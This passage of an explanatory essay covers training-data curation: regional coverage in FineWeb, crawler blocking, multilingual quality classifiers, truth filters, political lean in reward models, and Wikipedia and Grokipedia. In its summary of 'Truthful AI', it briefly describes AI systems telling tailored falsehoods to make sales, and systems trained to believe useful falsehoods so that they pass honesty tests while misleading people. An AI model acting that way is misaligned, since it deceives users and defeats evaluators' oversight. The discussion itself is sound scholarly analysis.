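*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) examined which regions are covered by the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. It worked out each document's region from its web address, using country endings and patterns from earlier crawls. This gave a region for 25.6% of documents. The addresses of the rest offered no usable clue.

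They also sorted topics into 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge and artefacts. Every category had at least 50 documents in every world region, but the amount of text differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. At a finer scale, they found 1.33 billion documents for British English and 546 for Chichewa in Malawi. An earlier version of the analysis, which used only about a fiftieth of the English text, had suggested that the Caribbean was missing. That gap disappeared when the researchers counted everything.

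Even where a corpus contains text from a region, local people may not have written it. In one study, more than half the documents came from a single website for 34% of language-region combinations. For 83 combinations, one website supplied all the documents, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that a web address doesn't show where an author lives or which culture the author belongs to. When they checked a sample of addresses with high-confidence labels, 22% of the labels matched the server's country and 41% matched the page's declared region. The cultural categories are even less reliable. Two human annotators agreed on them only slightly more than chance would predict, and the automatic labels matched the annotators' agreed answer in 22% of cases.

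FineWeb-CLaR describes only what remained after filtering, so someone would have to label the raw crawl in the same way to find out whether the filters caused the imbalance. The older evidence from C4 has the same limit. For every 10,000 C4 pages hosted in the United States, Dodge and colleagues found about 340 hosted in India and 3 in Nigeria, both of which have large English-speaking populations. Some Indian and Nigerian sites rent servers abroad, so these figures understate how much Indians and Nigerians publish.

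### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website owners also affect what a crawl contains. They can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit, though compliance is voluntary. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites. They then looked at 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning.

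| Outlets | Share that block OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

FineWeb changed in the direction we would expect from these refusals. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from "hyperpartisan" sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, though these two figures are probably percentages of only the text from sites with a political score.

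"Hyperpartisan" here describes a site's audience, scored by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. Word pairs typical of the left-wing group include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH" (the American medical research agency), while the right-wing group's include "Jesus" with "God". University and church websites therefore probably count as hyperpartisan, so a larger share of hyperpartisan sites doesn't necessarily mean more propaganda.

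Refusals may have caused the shift, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that they did. In September 2022, sites with balanced and one-sided audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0%, but by 2025 those with balanced audiences blocked it much more often. People may also have published different things in 2020 and 2025. If refusals were responsible, most of the lost text should have come from sites that began blocking the crawler between those years.

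The share of FineWeb that meets FineWeb-Edu's standard rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, even though over 20% of the text that FineWeb-Edu collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from the same pages. This is evidence against a general decline, but the scores came from FineWeb-Edu's own classifier, which rewards an encyclopedic style. The spread of machine-written text could therefore have raised the scores without making the web more educational.

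This gap arises partly because people chose to withhold their work, unlike most gaps in training data. It also affects developers unequally. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for example, have licensing agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while blocking others.

### Extending English classifiers to other languages

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was designed for English. To extend it to other languages, Sabolčec and colleagues translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the classifier. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original documents, using a multilingual embedding model.

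They report that this process adds no regional or cultural bias if the English classifier and the embedding model are unbiased. Some of their results are reassuring. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, models trained on the selected text scored slightly higher than models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-2 without a quality classifier. The scores were 29.1% against 28.2% with one billion parameters, and 38.2% against 38.0% with eight billion. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, training on text selected by the adapted classifier gave a score of 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for a competing multilingual classifier.

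The paper's conclusion repeats the claim without the condition, although the condition matters a great deal. The network learns to reproduce the English classifier's scores, so improving its accuracy also makes it copy that classifier's faults more closely in other languages. The researchers show that it applies the English criteria even to languages absent from its training. They call FineWeb-Edu's prompt "culture-neutral", although it rewards relevance to school curricula, which differ between countries and often omit traditional knowledge. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the English classifier also favours Wikipedia's style. Communities that write less like Wikipedia would therefore lose more pages in every language.

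The tests would also have trouble detecting such a loss. The eight-billion-parameter models had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before they saw 63 billion tokens of selected text, which is less than 1% as much. CulturalBench's results for single countries rest on few questions, and the French scores of 64.3% and 57.1% would fit nine and eight correct answers out of 14. The CulturalBench comparison also has no model that received the same extra training on text that had not been filtered for quality.

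The researchers kept the top 10% of documents within each language, so the classifier couldn't reduce any language's share of the data. It could still affect whose writing was kept within a language such as Arabic or Spanish. FineWeb-CLaR's labels allow a rough check, for instance by comparing how many Egyptian and Moroccan pages in Arabic pass the cut-off.

### How to tell the causes apart

The three possible causes predict different results in tests that a developer could run.

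| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences in quality | Readers who don't know the authors grade pages for the quality sought | Pages with equal grades get similar filter scores, whichever group wrote them |
| A proxy for style or prestige | Editors change a page's style but keep its content | The filter's score changes although the readers' grade doesn't |
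| Unequal presence on the web | Researchers measure each group's share of the text before and after every filter | The share is already low before the first filter |

Teachers could grade a sample of the school newspaper articles for accuracy without knowing which school each came from. If the filter still scored rural articles lower than urban ones with the same grade, it would be penalising something other than accuracy. If the gap disappeared, the filter would be picking up a real difference in accuracy, perhaps because some schools can't afford an adviser for the paper.

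The graders have their own standards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that readers trust news more when it matches their politics, and that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes have gone to white authors. A developer could recruit graders from both rural and urban schools, though they may disagree about which articles are good. The developer would also have to tell them what to grade, such as accuracy or polished prose. Discarding a clumsy but accurate report on a county fair is a mistake if the filter is meant to select for accuracy, but not if it is meant to select for polished prose.

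## Can truthfulness be turned into a test for data?

People may call a news report "truthful" because its claims are true, because readers can check them, because the newspaper has a good record, or because the reporter believes what she wrote. A curator who wants truthful training data has to choose which of these to test for.

### Four properties of a truthful text

A claim is true if the world is the way the claim describes it. It is verifiable if someone could use available evidence to find out whether it is true. A source is reliable if most of its claims are true, and a speaker is sincere if she believes what she says.

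Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate truth from sincerity when they propose standards for what AI systems say. They call a system truthful if, for every statement S,

states(S) ⇒ true(S),

and honest if

states(S) ⇒ believes(S).

The arrow means "only if". An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods, and a misinformed liar may tell the truth by accident. The village healer is sincere, and her claim about the bark tea may well be true. The claim can be verified, but nobody has done so.

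Five other kinds of text show how far the four properties can diverge.

| Text | Is it true? | Can anyone verify it? | Is the source reliable? | Is the speaker sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel about a London banker | Most of its events never happened | The street names, yes, but checking the plot would be pointless | Perhaps about the period | The novelist doesn't present the plot as fact, so she isn't lying |
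| A scripture | Believers and non-believers disagree | Some of the history, but not the claims about God | Disputed for the same reasons | Probably, though the writers are often unknown |
| A news report that quotes a banker's lie | The report is true and the quoted sentence is false | Yes, from the bank's accounts | The newspaper is, the banker isn't | The reporter is, the banker isn't |
| A 1950 textbook that gives humans 48 chromosomes | Mostly, but the right number is 46 | Yes, with a microscope | It was when it came out, but parts are out of date | Yes |
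| A page reporting that many people think we use 10% of our brains | Yes, although the belief is false | Yes, with a survey | It depends on the website | Presumably |

If a curator drops every page that contains a false sentence, she loses the news report and the page about brains, though both are accurate. She also loses most fiction. Evans and colleagues note that a very strict standard for AI speech would treat even telling a story or a joke without a caveat as a violation. If a curator drops whatever nobody can verify, she loses private memories and most theology, including any that is true. Selecting for sincerity doesn't help much either, because the textbook's writers sincerely believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, and she can rarely tell what a writer believed.

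A test for truthfulness would work better if it judged what a writer asserts separately from what she quotes, reports or imagines. But this requires a scorer that can follow context. A classifier that works from words and short phrases, like the one in *DataComp-LM*, can't easily tell the banker's lie from the report that exposes it, because the two use much the same words.

### Ways to test a page for truth

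The most direct method is to split a page into claims and check each one. Evans and colleagues outline a procedure for scoring statements by AI systems that would also work on web pages. Evaluators first list the meanings a statement could have. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. Evaluators then score each meaning for accuracy from 0 to 1, weight the score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way, and add up the results. If 90% of listeners would think of height, the Everest sentence scores 0.9.

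Nobody could check every claim in a whole training set by hand. Suppose an average page makes 20 claims and a person needs one minute to check each. Checking the 9.7 billion web pages that remained for Olmo 3 after deduplication would take about 1.6 million working years. Evans and colleagues suggest training software that costs little to run to predict what a thorough investigation would find. The software would check most statements, and only the uncertain ones would be investigated thoroughly.

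The curator also has to combine the scores for single claims into a score for the page. If each of 20 claims has an independent 97% chance of being true, the chance that the page contains no falsehood is 0.97^20, or 54%. A rule that accepts only flawless pages would therefore reject many long, careful articles. Averaging the scores can hide a grave falsehood. A page with ten slightly inaccurate claims, each scoring 0.8, has an average error of 0.2, while a page with nine true claims and one that recommends a fatal dosage, scoring 0, has an average error of only 0.1. Evans and colleagues, who discuss this problem for whole AI systems, suggest raising each error to a power before averaging. With a power of 3, the average errors become 0.008 and 0.1, so the page with the fatal dosage now scores worse. By choosing the power, the curator decides how much worse one grave falsehood is than many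 small ones.

Rating sources takes far less work, since one rating covers every page on a site. But a reliable newspaper still prints errors, and a site may be excellent on gardening and unreliable on vaccines. Rating organisations concentrate on news outlets, so the healer's website has no rating. If a curator drops unrated sites, the data loses most personal writing, but keeping them leaves most of the web untested. Many of the highest-rated outlets also block OpenAI's training crawler.

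A curator could instead defer to expert consensus, which is probably the best guide on questions that experts have studied for a long time. But on new questions, the consensus can lag behind the evidence. Evans and colleagues give the example of a health agency that wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne, a claim that was then hard to verify. A filter based on the consensus at the time could have removed pages that turned out to be right. It can also be unclear whether experts agree. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes seven pathologists who examined slides of rat livers for tumours in 1990. They couldn't agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted. In the published article, four votes out of seven counted as a "consensus".

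Asking a language model is the only one of these methods that can easily cover both millions of topics and billions of pages. But the model learned from the same web it is supposed to check. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brains. It had learned to predict what people write, which includes claims like these. Current models know much more, but they still have little reliable text to learn from when few people have written about a subject or when most of those who have are wrong. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gave GPT-5 mini the correct answers, which a curator usually doesn't have.

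Several models can do better than one if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Evans and colleagues propose such a group of AI evaluators and warn that it wouldn't remove errors that all its members share. Models trained on overlapping copies of the web probably share many errors.

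### Why "Truthful AI" asks for less than truth

Evans and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that choose their statements to achieve a goal, such as making a sale, with little regard for whether they are true. They call the resulting falsehoods "lies", even if the system has no beliefs or intentions. One such system could tell millions of people falsehoods tailored to each person. The researchers want a standard that outsiders can enforce, and they consider several candidates.

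A ban on harmful falsehoods would require somebody to trace the effects of each statement, which takes a lot of work and misses indirect harm. A ban on dishonesty would require a way to find out what a system believes, and developers could evade the ban by building systems that nobody can interpret. Training could also reward a system for believing falsehoods that are useful to say, so that it would pass an honesty test while misleading people. A ban on all false statements would punish mistakes that nobody could have avoided, because neither the evaluators nor the AI system can always determine what is true.

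Evans and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement in two steps. First, evaluators look for statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, given everything known at the time of the evaluation. What counts as unacceptable depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds. Second, they object only if the falsehood was negligent, meaning that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise the problem. To judge this, they consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the topic, and what standards of evidence apply, but not why the system made the statement.

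Suppose an AI shop assistant claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, but the hat blocks only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI systems selling hats would have given a more accurate answer or admitted that they didn't know, so the standard rises as AI improves. If all sellers have the same incentive to exaggerate, the evaluators can build their own systems for comparison. A company can't excuse a falsehood by saying its system is especially weak, because that would reward companies for using weak systems.

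The proposal limits how confidently a system can make claims on questions that the evaluators can't settle. The system could not flatly state that a high minimum wage leaves employment unchanged, but it could say that the evidence seems to point that way and that many people disagree. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, if it added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. Evans and colleagues want to allow such claims because the consensus is sometimes wrong.

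Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people reported afterwards. Either could be a new organisation, a government standards body, an industry scheme, or a department of a company that runs an app store. Evans and colleagues also consider looser arrangements modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on the answers to questions. They don't choose between these options, but call for small experiments first.

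Evans and colleagues warn that a political party might appoint sympathetic judges, who would then declare the party's opinions true. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the first judges had approved, so the error could outlast the party. They also warn that even honest institutions could slowly become dogmatic. As safeguards, they propose that AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats and that new evidence should override precedent. Having several evaluation bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but would also give that group more bodies to try to capture. Whether any standard of truth can stay politically neutral is a separate and large question.

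### From what a model says to what it reads

*Truthful AI* mainly sets standards for a model's statements, but it also proposes changes to training data. Developers could give more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts, and less to unreliable pages. They could also mark which claims in a text are false, or include maps, measurements and databases to help a model connect sentences with the world.

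These measures may help, but a model trained only on true statements could still produce false ones. When researchers in Oxford asked GPT-3 for the nearest supermarket, its answer was the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. Somebody may have written that truthfully about a town in the United States, but it was false in Oxford. Models also have trouble learning when to answer "I don't know" from human writing, because the writers' knowledge was different from the model's.

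A model can learn from falsehoods without repeating them. If a patient asks about a miracle cure, a model trained on both the seller's claims and the evidence against them can explain what is wrong with the claims. So a curator has a reason to keep some false pages, even though no AI system should present their claims as its own opinion.

Negligence is a poor test for training data. Biologists accepted the figure of 48 in 1950, so printing it in the textbook wasn't negligent, but a model that repeats it today will still mislead pupils. The curator needs to know whether a claim is false now, whoever was to blame. Adding caveats works better, since a date and a note that biologists later corrected the number would turn the old textbook into a useful record of how knowledge changed.

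The risk of capture also applies to filtering data, and may be worse there. Evans and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their standards would limit what AI systems say and not what they think. Removing a page from the training data affects both. People can report a false answer to an adjudicator, but they can hardly complain about a missing page they never knew existed. A developer who adopted a truth filter would therefore need to publish its rules and a sample of what it removed.

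### How much evidence is enough?

None of the tests gives certainty, so a curator has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether such a decision can be free of moral judgement.

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can't test whether a hypothesis is true without making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". In Rudner's example, we need more confidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such mistakes "inductive risk".

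Douglas argues that scientists take these risks well before they reach a conclusion. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists reclassified the same slides of liver tissue in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts. Pathologists may leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical if they call every borderline growth harmless, or burden industry with needless rules if they call every one cancerous. Hiding the dose from the pathologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

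Similarly, if annotators who label web pages are told to mark doubtful claims as false, a classifier trained on their labels will be strict even before anyone chooses a threshold.

Douglas also argues that values can affect how much evidence we demand but are not themselves evidence. A curator may reasonably want more proof for a page about fever than for one about a fair, but she should not lower her estimate of how likely the bark is to work because she dislikes folk medicine.

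Defenders of value-free science have argued that scientists don't need to make this decision. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argues that they only need to work out how probable a hypothesis is, and other people can decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong.

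*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers a broader version of Jeffrey's reply. Scientists can report a range of probabilities instead of a single one, or explain what follows from certain assumptions, as the UN's climate panel does. They can also weaken a claim until no reasonable person would doubt it. Douglas objects that any statement of uncertainty might itself be mistaken, and that deciding this doesn't matter requires a moral judgement. Betz considers such doubts unreasonable, like doubting that the external world exists.

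Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, uses newer theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's position. *Inductive risk* (2022) concludes that an ideally rational scientist wouldn't have to make the kind of moral judgements that threaten value-free science, but that in some cases she should make them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

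A curator can follow Jeffrey's advice only part of the way. She can label the healer's page with a probability of 0.3 for the claim about the bark, without taking any view on how bad an error would be. But she also has to decide how many times to include the page in the training set, and the probability alone doesn't settle that. Similarly, Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that practical pressures, including the need to communicate results in a particular form, force experts who advise governments to make value judgements. The form of a training set is even more restrictive, because a page is either in it or not.

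Another reason to keep the probability separate from the decision is that people with very different values will use the model. A training set resembles public communication in this respect. John argues in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* that the case from inductive risk doesn't apply when scientists address the public, and that they should then keep moral and political values out of their findings. If a developer publishes its estimates of what is true separately from its thresholds, others can accept the estimates and choose their own thresholds.

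### Deriving a threshold

Hempel observed that a decision about a hypothesis has four possible outcomes, which for a curator are keeping a truth, dropping a falsehood, keeping a falsehood and dropping a truth. Suppose that the first two cost nothing. Let F be the cost of keeping a falsehood, T the cost of dropping a truth, and p the probability that the document is true. Then

expected cost of keeping = (1 − p) × F

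expected cost of dropping = p × T.

The curator should keep the document if keeping costs no more than dropping, which means that (1 − p)F ≤ pT. Adding pF to both sides gives F ≤ p(F + T), and therefore

keep the document if p ≥ F / (F + T).

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. Suppose four pages about fever remedies have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the healer's page has 0.3.

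| Cost of a kept falsehood to a dropped truth | Threshold | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 |

Three curators could agree on every probability and still build three different datasets. Suppose about 300 of 1,000 pages like the healer's are true. The middle curator drops all 1,000, losing the 300 true pages to avoid the 700 false ones. The last curator considers losing a true page four times as bad as keeping a false one. For her, losing 300 true pages is as bad as keeping 1,200 false ones. The set has only 700 false pages, so she keeps it.

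The formula also works in reverse. A developer who keeps pages at 0.6 and above is acting as if a kept falsehood were one and a half times as bad as a lost truth, even if no one at the company discussed it. Critics can then ask whether that ratio is sensible for the subject.

No single ratio is likely to suit the whole web. F is high for a page about drug doses and low for one about the winner of a pumpkin contest. T is close to zero if thousands of other pages state the same truth, but high if the page is the only record of it. A fixed threshold therefore tends to be too strict with rare knowledge. The two harms may also fall on different people. A sick child suffers if the model recommends a useless tea, while the healer's village loses out if the page is excluded. Combining both harms in one ratio hides the question of whether one group may fairly bear a loss for another's benefit.

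The scores must also be calibrated probabilities. Evans and colleagues call a system calibrated if about a share p of the statements to which it gives probability p are true. If only 60% of the pages that a classifier scores at 0.8 are true, a curator who accepts those pages lets in twice as many false ones as she expects. The probability also depends on what she takes a page to claim. For the healer's page, it is 0.3 if the claim is that the remedy works, but close to 1 if the claim is that the ​custom exists.

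### Can "slavery is wrong" be true?

The formula needs a probability that a sentence is true. Many texts contain sentences such as "slavery is wrong", and philosophers disagree about whether these can be true at all. Their dispute is about what people are doing when they call something wrong, not about whether to oppose slavery.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what any person or culture believes. For a realist, "slavery is wrong" is true in the same way as "humans have 46 chromosomes", and it was true even when most people in power denied it. A realist curator can use the formula as it stands. She would give the sentence a probability close to 1 and treat an 1850 pamphlet defending slavery as making a false claim.

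Error theorists agree with realists that moral sentences try to describe moral facts, but think that no such facts exist. They conclude that every claim that something is right or wrong is false, much as every claim about what witches can do by magic is false. An error theorist would give "slavery is wrong" a probability of zero, which is below any threshold the formula can produce if false pages do any harm. The truth filter would then remove abolitionist sermons along with the pamphlet. Error theorists can detest slavery as much as anyone and may want a model to learn from the sermons, but they would have to justify including them on grounds other than truth, such as the sermons' good effects.

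Expressivists think that "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude, roughly disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. On early versions of this view the sentence is neither true nor false, so asking for its probability makes no more sense than asking for the probability of the healer's prayer. A curator who held this view would have to exempt moral sentences from the truth test and judge them separately. Many later expressivists accept a minimal idea of truth, on which calling a sentence true just repeats it. Evans and colleagues use a similarly undemanding account, in which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Such an expressivist can call "slavery is wrong" true, but in doing so she condemns slavery again, so her truth labels on moral pages would record her own moral attitudes.

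Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person, so they would find the label "true" incomplete on its own, like a time without a time zone. The curator has to specify whose standards she means. The pamphlet was correct by the standards of many slave owners in 1850. A relativist curator can refuse to use those standards, but she can't use the truth filter to choose between standards, so she has to defend her choice in some other way.

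A curator would still have to make moral choices under realism, although it might be the most attractive of the four to one who hoped that a test for truth would spare her from them. Realism implies that there is a right answer, but not that she can tell who knows it. In 1850, a slave owner and an abolitionist could both have been realists, each convinced that the other had the facts wrong.

We can find out which weather forecasters are reliable by comparing their forecasts with the weather. We can't check moral judges this way, because we would have to know the right moral answers before we could count anyone's mistakes. We can look for indirect signs of reliability, such as whether a judge knows the relevant facts, reasons consistently, and has nothing to gain from the verdict. A slave owner who defends slavery, for example, fails the last test. But well-informed people with nothing to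 gain still disagree about euthanasia and eating meat. Even a judge who had the right answer might lack the authority to impose it on everyone who uses a model.

These problems are also hard to confine to a separate set of moral texts, because a sentence such as "the overseer was cruel" both describes how a man behaved and condemns him. Betz notes that some philosophers cite words like "cruel" to argue that science can never be free of values.

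A curator can still have a text's factual claims checked without settling any of this. The 1850 pamphlet probably contains factual claims that support its moral conclusion, for instance about how long enslaved people lived or what happened to sugar harvests after emancipation. Historians can check those claims against plantation records. The curator could then keep the pamphlet and add a note listing the claims that the records contradict.

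## Does a standard of truth stay politically neutral?

A curator trains a model to score pages for truth by giving it a few thousand checked examples, and hopes it learns what true statements have in common. The model may also learn a political preference, even if none of the examples is about politics.

### An experiment with four collections of facts

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests for this side effect in reward models, which are trained to score answers. Developers use the scores to train an assistant. Santurkar and colleagues had found in 2023 that language models tend to move to the political left during post-training, but developers often reward truthful, helpful and harmless answers together at that stage. Fulay and colleagues wanted to know what happens when truth is the only goal.

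They used four collections of true and false statements. FEVER covers facts about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia, SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to draw false answers from language models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth collection, which has 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. The researchers removed the explicitly political items and trained models to give true statements high scores, using 12 combinations of collection and model size, with three sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

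The researchers then gave these models 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three existing reward models trained on people's general preferences also favoured the left-leaning statements.

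The lean varied by topic. Each figure below is the sum of the main effect and the correction for that topic, as reported by Fulay and colleagues. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Models trained on facts | Models trained on general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
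| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Different reward models use different units, so sizes can be compared only within a column. Results on taxation lean right in both columns, while results on the death penalty lean right only among the models trained on facts.

These models are now old and small, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on newer ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines the related question of whose opinions reward models favour. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines how post-training changes whose claims AI fact-checkers accept. It includes results for party labels but treats them as secondary because other factors could explain them.

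### Why did the left-leaning statements score higher?

Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the factual data by searching for keywords and checking the matches by hand. They found that about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political. One SciQ question, for example, asked what is mainly to blame for recent global warming, and the correct answer was "human actions". The researchers removed such items before training, but the lean still appeared. They concede that they used a largely American idea of what counts as political, so they may have missed some.

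The models might also have learned to respond to style. If false statements contain "not" more often, and right-leaning statements do too, a model could score both lower because of that word. To check, the researchers trained a much simpler model that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words. On the machine-written facts, its political lean was similar to that of the larger models, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three collections, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. This test would miss subtler features such as tone, which differs in the clean energy pair, where one statement is a hopeful promise and the other is a complaint.

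A third possibility is that the models had linked facts with left-leaning views during pretraining, before they were trained on any of the four collections. Web pages that explain science may often come from the same sites as left-leaning opinions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's word pairs are weak evidence of this, since "grants" with "NIH" was typical of sites that Democrats shared. A model that learns to reward scientific statements might then also reward whatever tends to appear near them. Fulay and colleagues suggest that pretraining may contribute but didn't test it. Researchers could test it by pretraining several models on different mixtures of text and repeating the experiment with each.

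The left-leaning statements might also have been closer to the evidence on average, which nobody tested either. This seems plausible for some statements about climate change. But the models trained on facts leaned less on climate change than on LGBTQ+ rights, where a typical pair of statements sets equal rights against traditional marriage. That is mostly a dispute about values, which facts alone can't settle, so closeness to the evidence probably isn't the whole explanation. Larger models leaned further left, but that doesn't help us choose between the last two explanations, because a larger model may have learned both more evidence and more associations.

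The test statements may be part of the problem, because GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides. When the researchers had a small language model classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones an average of only 65% for being conservative. Perhaps GPT-3.5 was worse at expressing conservative views. In a repeat of the experiment, conservatives and progressives could each write their own side's statements.

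### Neutral rules and neutral results

Even a filter that made no mistakes about truth could keep more claims from one political side than the other. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 factual claims about a proposed tax, and 800 of the first party's claims are true and 600 of the second's. The filter would keep 800 claims from the first party and 600 from the second. To keep equal numbers, the curator would have to drop 200 true claims or keep 200 false ones.

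A filter can be neutral in its rules, by treating equally well-supported claims alike whoever makes them, or neutral in its results, by keeping as much from each side. It can be both only if the two sides are right equally often. Fulay and colleagues measured neutrality in results, but they didn't know how many statements on each side were true, so they couldn't tell a biased scorer from an accurate one. Many of the statements also aren't true or false in a way an expert could check.

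A curator can test a filter's rules for political bias by collecting true claims that help the left and true claims that help the right, matching them for topic and strength of evidence, and comparing the share of each that the filter keeps. She would do the same with false claims. If the filter kept 95% of the true claims that help one side and 80% of those that help the other, it would be biased, regardless of how many claims it kept from each side in total.

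Politics can still enter through the choice of topics and the threshold for evidence. A curator who checks claims about crime more strictly than claims about pollution may help one party, even if they treat all crime claims alike. Somebody also has to decide which claims count as true in the test, and each side has to trust that judgement.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia handles this by making its editors rely on published sources. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim in a reliable source, and a second policy bars editors from adding their own research. If an anthropologist had published a book about the healer's village, an article could report that people there treat fever with the tea, but an editor who had tried the tea and felt better couldn't add that it works.

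Under a third policy, articles should keep a neutral point of view by presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion, separating facts from opinions, and not stating seriously contested claims as facts. When editors disagree, they argue on a public page attached to the article, and anyone can read that page and the article's earlier versions. On some disputed articles, only experienced editors may make changes.

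These policies depend on which sources count as reliable. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a list of 880 websites whose reliability Wikipedia's editors have often debated, rated from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". The list discourages some sources without strictly banning them. If editors trust more left-leaning newspapers than right-leaning ones, an article that summarises its sources faithfully will lean left too. Elon Musk has made roughly this complaint, calling Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda".

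Research gives the critics some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews several studies, including one from 2012 in which Greenstein and Zhu found that many Wikipedia articles on US politics were biased, though the amount and direction of the bias changed over time. In 2024, Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative language than left-of-centre ones. Negative language about a politician may be unfair or may reflect what the politician did, and counting negative words doesn't show which.

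Any slant in Wikipedia could reach a language model by several routes. Developers train on Wikipedia directly, OpenAI used it as an example of good text for the filter on GPT-3's training data, and the "facts" in the fact-checking dataset FEVER come from it.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the record

In June 2025, Musk announced that his company xAI would use its language model, Grok, to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. Maini and colleagues applied the same kind of rewriting to harmful web text, but xAI's would be on a much larger scale, and one company's model would determine what counts as an error.

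Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12% of the number on English Wikipedia. Readers can request changes, which Grok reviews, though *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that the review process has changed repeatedly. In August 2026, *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported that no article seemed to have changed since 24 April and that requests were piling up unexamined. Edits have since resumed, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026), which covers an update that Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, released on 30 September.

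Nobody has publicly confirmed that the company has retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. Grokipedia may reach other models anyway. Vlahos and colleagues point to reports that language models cite it, and warn that future models might train on it. If a crawler collected its pages, they would probably score well with quality classifiers, since FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives higher scores to Wikipedia-style text.

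### How the two encyclopedias compare

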